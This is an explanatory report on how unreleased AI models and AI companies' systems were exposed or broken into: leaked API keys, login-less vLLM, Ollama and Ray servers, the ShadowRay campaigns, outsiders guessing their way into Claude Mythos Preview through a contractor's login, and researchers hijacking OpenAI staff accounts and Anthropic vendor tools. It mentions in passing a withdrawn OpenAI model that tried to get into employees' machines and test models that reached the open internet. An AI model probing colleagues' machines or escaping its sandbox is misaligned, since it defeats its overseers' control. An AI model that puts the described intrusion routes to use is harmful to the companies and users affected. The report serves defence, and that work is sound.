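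Stolen access also helps people carry out cyberattacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC also said that AI can find "in minutes" a forgotten key or unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company that leaves a key in public for two months today is therefore taking a bigger risk than xAI was in early 2025. The weaknesses are old, and the agency thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

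No misuse of either xAI key is documented. Caturegli and GitGuardian established what the keys could access, and neither reported signs that anyone else had used them. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because outsiders can't see the requests made with a key. xAI could have checked its own records, but it didn't answer Krebs's questions about the first leak and doesn't seem to have published findings about either one. Those records may also have been incomplete. By default, xAI now deletes the content of customers' API requests after 30 days. If the same rule covered the employee's account in 2025, the content of the first month's requests was already gone when xAI revoked the key.

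## Model servers left open without a login

An outsider had to find a leaked key to use xAI's private models, but a model server that a researcher starts by hand may not require a key. Access to such a server depends on whether the software requires a login and which network connections it accepts, and the researcher may never have checked either setting.

### Starting a server by hand

vLLM is open-source software for serving large models. Red Hat's documentation explains that a single command, `vllm serve`, loads a model and opens an endpoint in the same format as OpenAI's API, so colleagues can keep their existing tools and change only the address. The server requires a key only if the person starting it sets one. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, callers could get around the key in every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.

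Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has no login either, and its documentation says that the local API "does not require authentication". A new installation is protected because it answers only at localhost, an address that a computer uses to connect to itself. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ollama's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the software, answers on every network connection, and that tutorials tell users to change the setting so that they can reach the model from another computer. A researcher who wants to share a model with a team has to do much the same, which removes the only protection.

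Ray spreads a program over a group of machines, called a cluster, and AI teams use it to train and serve models. Users send it jobs, which can contain any code. Ray had no login of its own until November 2025, when version 2.52 introduced an optional one. According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on when a script starts a cluster on the user's own machine, but someone who starts a cluster by hand without first creating a token gets only a warning. Ray's development documentation says that from version 2.61, starting a cluster by hand without a token fails unless the user deliberately switches the login off.

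Ray's token is a bearer credential, like xAI's keys. Everyone who uses the cluster shares it, it never expires, and Ray stores it as plain text by default. The token can block someone who happens to find the server, but the company can't use it to identify which employee sent a request.

### ShadowRay

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been taking over open Ray clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists victims in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other fields.

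To run a job on a cluster, the attackers only had to send it to the cluster's control page, which is how Ray is designed to work. Most of the jobs that Oligo describes mined cryptocurrency on the victims' expensive processors. The job histories also showed that attackers had copied files of scrambled passwords.

The attackers could have taken much more, including database passwords, private models and keys to OpenAI, Slack and payment accounts. On one cluster, Oligo watched a model answer a user's question, and an attacker could have changed the reply. Oligo has much more evidence of what the attackers could have taken than of what they did take.

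*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025. The attackers sent Ray servers across the internet a small job that told each one to contact an address they were watching. Any server that did so had run their code. They then had Ray list every machine in the cluster and run their malware on each one, so a single accepted job gave them the whole cluster. The malware used about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and hid its use of graphics chips from Ray's display.

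This time the attackers stole database passwords. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found model weights on some of the compromised machines. One server was connected to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. For an unreleased model, exposed weights are worse than an open chat endpoint, because a stranger who has copied them still has them after the server is closed.

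Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and includes some decoys set up to attract attackers. Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

### Why Ray had no login

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, knew about the missing login before Oligo's first report, because security researchers had reported it in 2023 along with four other flaws. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that it was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Its reasoning was that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the control page already has permission to run code. In Anyscale's view, the way to protect a cluster was to keep untrusted machines from reaching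 it.

Anyscale also worried that users would rely too much on "the facade of security" a login gave them and neglect the network around it. The flaw in vLLM's key check suggests that this worry was reasonable. But many users were neglecting the network anyway, and they had no login to protect their servers. Oligo found that even Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, encouraged people to open the control page on every network connection.

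Ray's maker disputed that this was a flaw, and many security scanners ignore disputed flaws, so a company could run its usual checks and get no warning about Ray. Bishop Fox, one of the firms that had reported the problem, advised users to isolate their clusters or put a separate login in front of the control page.

Anyscale promised in 2023 to eventually add a login as an extra layer, and did so two years later. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". The flaw's public record, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), still marks it as disputed.

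### How many servers are open

In the newest count of open Ollama servers, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675. According to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), Rapid7 checked each server's list of models for signs that a stranger had added some, and found them on 4,209 servers, or about 55%. The true share of servers used by strangers could be higher, since a visitor who only asks questions adds nothing to the list.

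Xu and colleagues made the most thorough count. Every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, they tried Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel it listens on) at every address in IPv4, the older but still common internet address system. They counted each address that gave the expected Ollama reply. They found 10,473 open servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last.

Over the whole year they saw 152,137 addresses, about a quarter of them for only one day each. Larger totals in the press are often also cumulative. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that the count covered 293 days and that about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity.

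The two scans may have counted differently, so Rapid7's lower figure doesn't show that the problem has halved since February. On a broader measure, Censys found that exposed AI-related infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Another broad search, by Mysterium VPN, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind a web login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

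A scan can miss some servers and count others that are of little use to a stranger. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on unusual ports, where Xu and colleagues didn't look. Censys also sent two simple questions to about 10,600 public servers, and only about 1,500 answered at least one.

A scan also can't show what a model is, because it reads only the name the owner chose. Most of the common names in the data from Xu and colleagues belong to models anyone can download. The most common was smollm2:135m, a tiny model of 271 megabytes. A stranger who finds a server running one of these models gains little except free computing power.

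*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the company Vectoral put online in late October, made to look like carelessly configured copies of vLLM, Ollama and similar software. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received requests from 11,312 addresses, but requests to generate output came from only about 6% of those addresses (roughly 680). About three quarters of all requests were for things like model lists and version numbers. A researcher who opens a server to the internet for one afternoon could therefore have it added to someone's list of open servers, even if nobody uses the model that day.

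### One laptop inside a private network

Nearly all of these servers could be reached from the public internet. The obvious remedy is to keep model servers on a private network that only the company's own machines can join. Employees then prove who they are when they connect, and researchers don't have to set up a login for every experiment. This works well against outsiders. A properly closed network would have kept out both ShadowRay campaigns and hidden the servers from outside scans.

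It works much less well once an intruder is inside. Suppose malware has infected the laptop of Maya, the engineer in the earlier example. The laptop is already on the private network, so the malware can try nearby addresses until it finds a researcher's improvised server for an unreleased model. It can then send prompts to the model without Maya's password, her hardware key or any entitlement. Any log the server keeps may show only the laptop's network address.

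Anyscale now accepts much of this. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, warns that every machine inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized" to send work to a Ray cluster. The article describes a flaw that let an attacker in if a developer running Ray opened a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari. The attacker did not need to install anything on the developer's laptop first.

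To block requests from web pages, Ray checked a label that browsers attach to them, but those two browsers let a page change it. The attacker then used DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the developer's own machine as the same place. The page could then send Ray a job, which Ray would run. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

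The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that one Windows setup of NVIDIA's NemoClaw software left Ollama open to the same trick, so a web page could have planted lasting instructions in the model.

An intruder who controls one job inside the network, such as one containing a tampered software package, may not need a laptop. ShadowRay 2.0 shows how far a single job can spread when a cluster treats every job as trusted. Parts of vLLM also rely on the network for security. vLLM's security guide for version 0.17 describes traffic between the machines that share a large model as "insecure by default" and tells operators to isolate those machines. The intruder could be an AI agent. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, but it could have entered a server with no login.

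Splitting the network into smaller parts would leave an intruder fewer servers to try. Ray's token would also have stopped the web page, which can't read or guess it. The token is a weaker defence against malware on Maya's laptop, because the laptop may hold a copy in a plain text file. Stopping that malware requires checks on the person, device and program, which are easier to enforce if all traffic passes through one gateway.

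The gateway needs a proper login too. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 gateways running LiteLLM, a common open-source product, and 294 accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234". Saglam now recommends both isolation and a login as "complementary controls".

### Have frontier developers made this mistake?

The evidence on open servers covers companies and individuals in general. There seems to be no public report of a frontier developer leaving an unreleased model on such a server. Oligo's first report lists OpenAI among the large organisations that use Ray, citing Anyscale, but doesn't name it as a victim. OpenAI may well run Ray behind strong controls.

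The nearest known case involves apps rather than model servers. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found 35,578 apps built with Grok that anyone could open without signing in. Some exposed internal data from X and from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). A frontier developer's internal information can evidently end up on a page with no login, though this case doesn't show that its models have been exposed in the same way.

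The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't scan a company's private network and might not recognize an unreleased model's name if they found it on the open internet. The company can check much more easily by running the same kind of scan from an ordinary employee's laptop to see which model servers respond without a login.

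## Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, 2026

In April 2026 a small group of AI enthusiasts spent at least two weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking capabilities. They got in through a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and already had a working login.

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview since February, heavily by the company's own account. On 7 April, Anthropic also began a limited release called Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations. The outsiders got in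 on the same day, through a contractor's access rather than an employee's account.

### What Bloomberg's source described

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April. Its account came largely from one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* identifies this person as the contractor. The source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, which are good evidence that the group had access. The claims about how the group found the model and what it did with it rest mostly on the word of someone who took part.

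Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the report at length. The group met in a private chat channel on Discord to look for information about unreleased models. Its members used bots to search GitHub and other unsecured sites for details that Anthropic and other developers had posted. The contractor already had permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software. To find Mythos Preview, the group made "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models.

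Kyars (2026), in a blog post comparing the coverage, found no public source that gives the actual location. The group may have guessed a web address, or it may have typed a new model name into a request to an address the contractor already used. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes security executive Shane Fry, who thought it was done "by just changing a model name". Fry was commenting from outside, so the quote doesn't confirm the method.

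Bloomberg's source said the group had not asked for help with hacking and preferred tasks like building simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. That was a sensible way to hide, because a filter for cyberattacks would not flag a request for a web page. A professional model tester also has good reason to send such requests.

### The leak at Mercor

Mercor is a startup that recruits people to help train AI models, and several leading developers use it. Attackers got into Mercor through the gateway software LiteLLM. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP and reports that Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. According to Kyars, the attackers claimed to have terabytes of source code, databases and data about Mercor's private network. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside*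 (2026) says Mercor confirmed the breach on 31 March, a week before the Mythos launch, but gets the launch date wrong by three days.

Bloomberg's source said that the stolen material revealed how Anthropic formatted the locations of its models. Nobody has reported that it contained a login for Mythos Preview. Mercor's leak seems to have given the group a pattern to follow, while the contractor supplied the access. Breached.Company conflated the leak with the access in a headline that said the group entered through Mercor's "backdoor". Bloomberg named Mercor but withheld the name of the company that had given the contractor access, so they are probably different firms.

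The model's name was also public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after a security lapse left details in a public database. Anthropic announced the name on 7 April. Someone who knew the pattern may have needed only to fill in the name. This could explain why the group got in on launch day and not during the previous six weeks, when Anthropic's staff were already using the model. However, the contractor's systems may not have had the model before launch day.

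### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". A vendor environment is a set of systems run by or for an outside contractor, with some access to the company's models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

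Anthropic's statement confirmed that there was an investigation and roughly where the company was looking. Anthropic did not confirm that the group had used the model, how the group had found it, or how many people were involved. It made the statement very early, when it may not have examined all the relevant logs. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from journalists two weeks after it began, though the company may have known more than it was willing to say.

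Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 23 April that the group still had access. It is unclear when Anthropic cut the group off. More than a month after Bloomberg's report, Harris's *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (2026) still distinguished what was known from what investigators had yet to verify. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a full account of its findings.

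Bloomberg's source also said that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". This is the most important claim for internal deployment, because dozens of organisations had legitimate access to Mythos Preview, while a model that Anthropic had not announced should have been available only to staff and perhaps a few testers. The claim is plausible, since a login and a naming pattern that worked for one model might well work for another. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for access to Mythos Preview, because the live demonstration was of that model and Anthropic's statement mentioned no other.

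Several commentators assumed that more dangerous people had got in too. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asked why anyone should think that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it's already been breached by China". There is no public evidence for this. On the other hand, a spy who got into the model would not demonstrate it to Bloomberg, so the public is more likely to hear about hobbyists. (The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had an obvious use for the model, did not have access, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out.)

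### Hiding a model and checking permission for it

A company can restrict access to a model by keeping its name and location secret. It can also check, each time someone requests the model, whether that person is entitled to use it.

Daniel works for a contractor that tests a model called heron-3. His program sends the developer's server a key, the name of the model and a question. Daniel has read about a new model called Osprey, so he changes "heron-3" to "osprey-1" and sends the request again.

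If the developer relies on hidden names, the server checks only that Daniel's key is valid and that a model called osprey-1 exists. Both are true, so it sends him an answer. The developer has treated proof of Daniel's identity as permission to use any model he can name.

If the developer uses entitlements, the server also checks which models Daniel may use. It finds only heron-3 and refuses the request. A careful developer sends the same error message whether a model doesn't exist or is off limits, so Daniel can't tell when he has guessed correctly. The server also logs each refusal, and a string of wrong names from one account would be a useful warning.

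Making the name harder to guess offers limited protection. If each name ends in a date and Daniel thinks Osprey dates from the past 90 days, a short script can try every possibility in a few minutes. A long random name would defeat the script, but every authorized user would need it, and it would turn up in their code, chat messages and error reports. Once it leaked, the developer would have to change it for everybody. With entitlements, the developer can cancel Daniel's access alone, and knowing the name isn't enough to use the model.

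Kyars blames the real incident more on authorisation that was too loosely tied to particular users and models than on the guessable name. This fits the published account well, because the group would have had little need to guess the model's location if the contractor's permission had covered Mythos Preview. It is still possible that the contractor's company had permission to use the model and that Anthropic checked only the company's permission, not the individual's.

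An entitlement would not have solved the whole problem, because several people used access that belonged to one person. If Daniel has permission to use Osprey and gives his key to four friends, the server will find his entitlement and answer all five. To stop the friends, the developer has to tie the key to Daniel's computer or notice that he seems to be working from five places at once.

### Why contractors' systems are weak points

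Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. This detail is uncertain, because most other coverage mentions only one contractor's own access, but shared accounts are a common problem. A firm that hires people for a few days at a time may find it easier to give them all one login than to set up and close an account for each. The developer's log then records everyone's activity under the same account, which makes an outsider's use hard to distinguish from a contractor's.

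Contractors may also work on their own computers. An AI company can require employees to use managed devices, but it has much less control over a freelancer's home laptop unless it supplies a machine or makes the freelancer work inside a remote desktop.

A vendor's worker can keep access after leaving because the developer depends on the vendor to report the departure. Breached.Company writes that the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which might suggest that the work was over, but The Next Web describes the person as currently employed by the contractor. If that is right, promptly removing former workers' access would not have prevented this incident.

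If workers reach a model through the vendor's own platform, the vendor may also hold the only record of which person sent each question. The developer then has to request that record during an investigation, and may find that the vendor kept very little. Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of wider access is more reassuring if it had complete logs than if it was waiting for a vendor's.

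Anthropic has had other trouble with outside firms. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models reached the open internet. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a report that AI agents used third-party software to break into Anthropic's business systems in October.

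### How dangerous is permission to ask questions?

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) ranked the kinds of access that outside evaluators may have to a closed model. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. They rated each kind of access against eight risks, from theft of the model to keys that stay active too long.

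Permission to change a model's weights or safety controls ranked as the most dangerous, because an intruder could alter how the model behaves for everyone. Permission to query the model or see its test results ranked lowest overall. The Discord group seems to have been able only to query the model. This order seems right, because an intruder who could copy or change the weights of Mythos Preview would have been a much bigger problem.

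However, Hurel and colleagues rate querying a high risk for getting around a model's safeguards, and a medium risk both for distillation and for use in real attacks. The rating for real attacks looks too low for Mythos Preview. They reserve "high" for access that is the main mechanism of a threat and without which the attack would be much harder. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. The engineers needed only to be able to query the model. Hurel and colleagues held their workshops in late 2025, before Anthropic's staff had the model, and they say that the ratings are only indicative and may change with context.

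They treat stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose as problems that make every other risk worse. Their remedies include hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, checklists for when a worker leaves, and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets any access. They also recommend endpoints limited to the task in the contract, and make the developer responsible for building them. Those endpoints would probably have helped most here. An expiry date does little against someone who is still employed, but an endpoint that offers only the models under test would have made the group's guess useless.

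### What carries over to a company's own staff

Some of these weaknesses are smaller inside an AI company, which can manage its employees' laptops, knows when they leave, and can keep the logs itself. But hidden names offer even less protection there. Employees see the names and addresses of models in code, documents and chat every day, so an employee, or someone using an employee's account, may not have to guess them. If any valid staff login works for any model, one stolen login gives access to all of them.

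The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. Lindner thought that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use Mythos Preview, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing a login or lending it to someone, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 2% with 20 users and about 86% with 2,000.

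## Researchers break into OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview started with a contractor's working login. Two teams of security researchers broke into AI companies from outside without such a login. In July 2026, one team took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. In October, the other got into Anthropic's business systems and reached Slack messages about the company's advanced models. Neither team is publicly known to have used an unreleased model, though the first may have come close.

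### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's customers help one another on a public forum, community.openai.com. It runs on software called Discourse, and the company that makes Discourse hosts it. The forum has a "Sign in with OpenAI" button, and three researchers at the security firm Hacktron suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use that button to get into other OpenAI services. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they tested the idea.

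The researchers first uploaded a specially made image to the forum. The image exploited a flaw in libheif, software that helped Discourse read uploaded photos, and let them run their own commands on the forum's server. They then took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, which also gave them access to the coding agent Codex. They could reach OpenAI's internal code on GitHub through one employee's Codex.

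| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Hacktron starts studying how the forum handles uploaded images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron takes control of the forum's server |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Hacktron reports the problem to OpenAI's bug bounty programme |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | Hacktron enters employees' accounts, proposes a harmless change to OpenAI's code and stops |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

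Hacktron says it went from its first discovery to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. The fix came about 14 hours after the first report, on a Saturday. OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on 1 September.

The 72 hours do not include all of Hacktron's preparation. The team had begun studying frontier AI companies a few months earlier and already understood OpenAI's services well. It also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the forum's image software, and the model found that some security fixes were missing. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026), the team used the newer Opus 5 to link the two flaws into one attack.

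### How a forum login became a ChatGPT login

A break-in at a help forum should normally affect only the forum. The second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, made this one much worse.

Suppose that Maya, the engineer in the earlier example, wants to answer a customer's question on her company's forum. She clicks the sign-in button, and her browser takes her to the company's login service. She is already signed in there, so the service sends her back with a short-lived proof of who she is. The forum never receives her password. An intruder who controls the forum can read that proof, but it should be valid only for the forum, so the intruder could post messages in Maya's name and do little else.

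According to rootxharsh and colleagues, anyone who controlled OpenAI's forum could have taken over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of any customer or employee who logged in to it. They attribute this to a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on (SSO).

A chat service might, for example, check that a proof comes from the company's login service but not which application it is for, and so accept a proof meant for the forum. Or the login service might send a proof meant for the chat service to any address that ends in the company's name, including the forum's. Either mistake would let someone who controls the forum collect logins for the chat service.

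Maya's password and hardware key don't help in either case, because she really did log in and the login service identified her correctly. The problem is that her proof of login is valid in too many places or goes to the wrong one.

OpenAI fixed its side two days before Discourse had a fix ready for the forum software, which suggests that OpenAI could protect its accounts without waiting for its vendor. It would also have been safer from the start if the public forum login had been separate from staff work accounts.

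OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a stricter setting called Advanced Account Security, which it says blocks account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the owner to logins. Stronger account recovery would not have helped against Hacktron, which didn't need to recover an account. Shorter sessions might have given Hacktron less time, and an alert might have warned an employee if the takeover counted as a login. A login tied to the employee's own laptop would probably have worked better.

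Criminals also look for live sessions, which they can steal without exploiting a flaw in SSO. Okta, a company that sells login services, examined a collection of data that malware had copied from people's computers. It found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them set by OpenAI. A thief can't read such a token but may be able to use it until it expires. When the collection appeared on 2 August 2026, 1,843 of its login tokens, encrypted and unencrypted, were still valid.

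### What comes with an employee's AI account

Someone who gets into an AI account may also reach the code repositories, chat systems and email that its owner has connected to it. A stolen password usually opens only one service, and careful companies also require a second proof of identity. Hacktron didn't have to get past GitHub's login because the employee had already done so when connecting GitHub to Codex.

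The account also comes with Codex, an agent that can take actions. Hacktron used the employee's Codex to open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. The request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and problem reports in one sequence, so more than a million entries came before it. A malicious proposal might not have stood out, although somebody at OpenAI would presumably have had to approve it before it took effect.

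The researchers chose a harmless proposal so that they could prove their access without reading anything sensitive. A thief would be more interested in reading sensitive messages, and a connected agent makes them easier to find. Without one, an outsider who gets into a company's Slack has to work out which of thousands of conversations matter. With one, the thief can ask for every message that mentions an unreleased model or contains a password. The agent's activity may not look odd, since employees use their agents for the same sort of work.

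The damage a thief can do depends on which services the employee has connected. rootxharsh and colleagues say a thief could theoretically reach GitHub, Slack and email, but they demonstrated access only to GitHub. The risk can grow when an employee connects another service, such as a mailbox, even if the model and the login stay the same.

Even customers' accounts are worth stealing. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers offer AI access for 70% to 90% below normal subscription prices, some of it through hijacked accounts. An account connected to a frontier developer's source code would interest different, richer buyers.

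### Could Hacktron have used an unreleased model?

Hacktron says it entered employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and reached OpenAI's internal code. It doesn't say it used an unreleased model. Whether it could have depends on which models those employees were allowed to use and whether OpenAI offered those models through the same accounts.

OpenAI had at least one unreleased model in limited staff use around that time, the long-running model that it had earlier withdrawn. If one of the affected employees could choose that model from a menu in ChatGPT, Hacktron could probably have chosen it too, because the accounts evidently worked without an employee's computer. But OpenAI may have kept the model on a separate system, or none of the affected employees may have had permission to use it.

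OpenAI confirmed the fix nine hours and 19 minutes after Hacktron began working in the accounts. At the rate of 100 tokens a second assumed earlier, a thief could have collected about 3.4 million tokens from each account in that time. A thief who kept the flaw secret might have had much longer.

The code could also have helped a thief find models, since internal code is likely to contain their names and addresses. The group that used Mythos Preview needed little more than its contractor's login and a naming pattern.

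The researchers used ChatGPT and Codex exactly as their owners would have, so a safer model would not have stopped them. Some coverage, such as CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, made the intrusion sound like an attack on the model itself. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, is more accurate.

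### Cathedral gets into Anthropic's business software

The second team came from Cathedral, a security start-up. Four former members of the government's DOGE team had founded it months earlier, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October 2026. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the Post's reporting at length.

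Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The agents found a way in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration and sales. Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours. It told Anthropic and the software vendors about the flaws earlier in October but hasn't publicly named the vendors.

Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, details of job offers and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. They may have reached the Slack messages through another business tool. Such tools often have permission to read or post messages in a company's Slack, for instance so that a sales tool can announce a new customer, and an intruder who takes over a tool may also get its permission. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the agents did this.

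As with Hacktron, the headline figure of 12 hours leaves out earlier work. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* therefore points out that the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the search. That is still very fast, and an attacker who has read about this case can skip the part that failed.

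### How serious was it?

Cathedral presented the result as a national problem. Its draft described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around some of America's most important technology, and warned US companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software could put even the most advanced organisations at risk.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or its models' weights. It closed the route they had used and informed federal officials.

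That list covers most of what an AI company would least like to lose, but it doesn't mention the service through which staff use unreleased models. The phrase "limited set" suggests that the agents didn't reach that service, but "IT systems" is a broad term. At many companies the IT department resets passwords and decides who may use which application, so an intruder who controlled certain IT systems could create a login. Nothing public suggests that this happened at Anthropic, and the basic account records Anthropic mentions may have contained little more than names and email addresses.

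The Slack messages may be the most important loss for a model that is still secret, because employees use them to discuss what the model can do, where it fails and how they trained it. Fortune (2024) cites a New York Times report that an intruder had earlier got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024. Companies may well have had similar breaches that they have not yet made public.

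Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government and to businesses, so an alarming result is good advertising. 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral has raised $160 million at a value of $1.4 billion, and that three federal agencies recently hired it for cybersecurity work. Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. It was also already in conflict with the Trump administration, which had barred it from federal systems after it refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

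Officials took Cathedral's side, at least in private. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who reasoned that if a few young people at a new company could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". This is a reasonable worry about the speed of the attack, though the official's government was one of Cathedral's customers.

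The most useful judgement comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, whom the Post asked to review the report. According to 凤凰网's summary, Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a difficulty for everyone, but that the case exposed failings in how Anthropic managed its software vendors and the company could have done better. Stamos also works for an AI company, but he had less at stake than either side and had read the draft. His view also fits the agreed facts, which are that the agents got further than they should have and that there is no evidence they reached a model.

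### What the bounty rules allowed

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of its bounty programme's rules and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Both statements could be true, since a researcher can read very little data and still test something the rules don't permit. Chowdhary notes that nobody has independently settled the dispute.

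The accusation of incomplete disclosure matters because, after an intrusion, a company has to work out which records the intruder opened and which passwords to replace. If the intruder's account is incomplete, the company has to rely on its logs, and a vendor may hold some of those.

OpenAI had a milder disagreement of this kind with Hacktron. The company's bounty programme excluded tests on the forum because Discourse hosts it. OpenAI said it paid the bounty for the flaw on its own side, not for what the team had done to Discourse. Hacktron had also entered the employees' accounts several hours after first reporting the problem, to prove how serious it was. OpenAI doesn't seem to have objected to this publicly.

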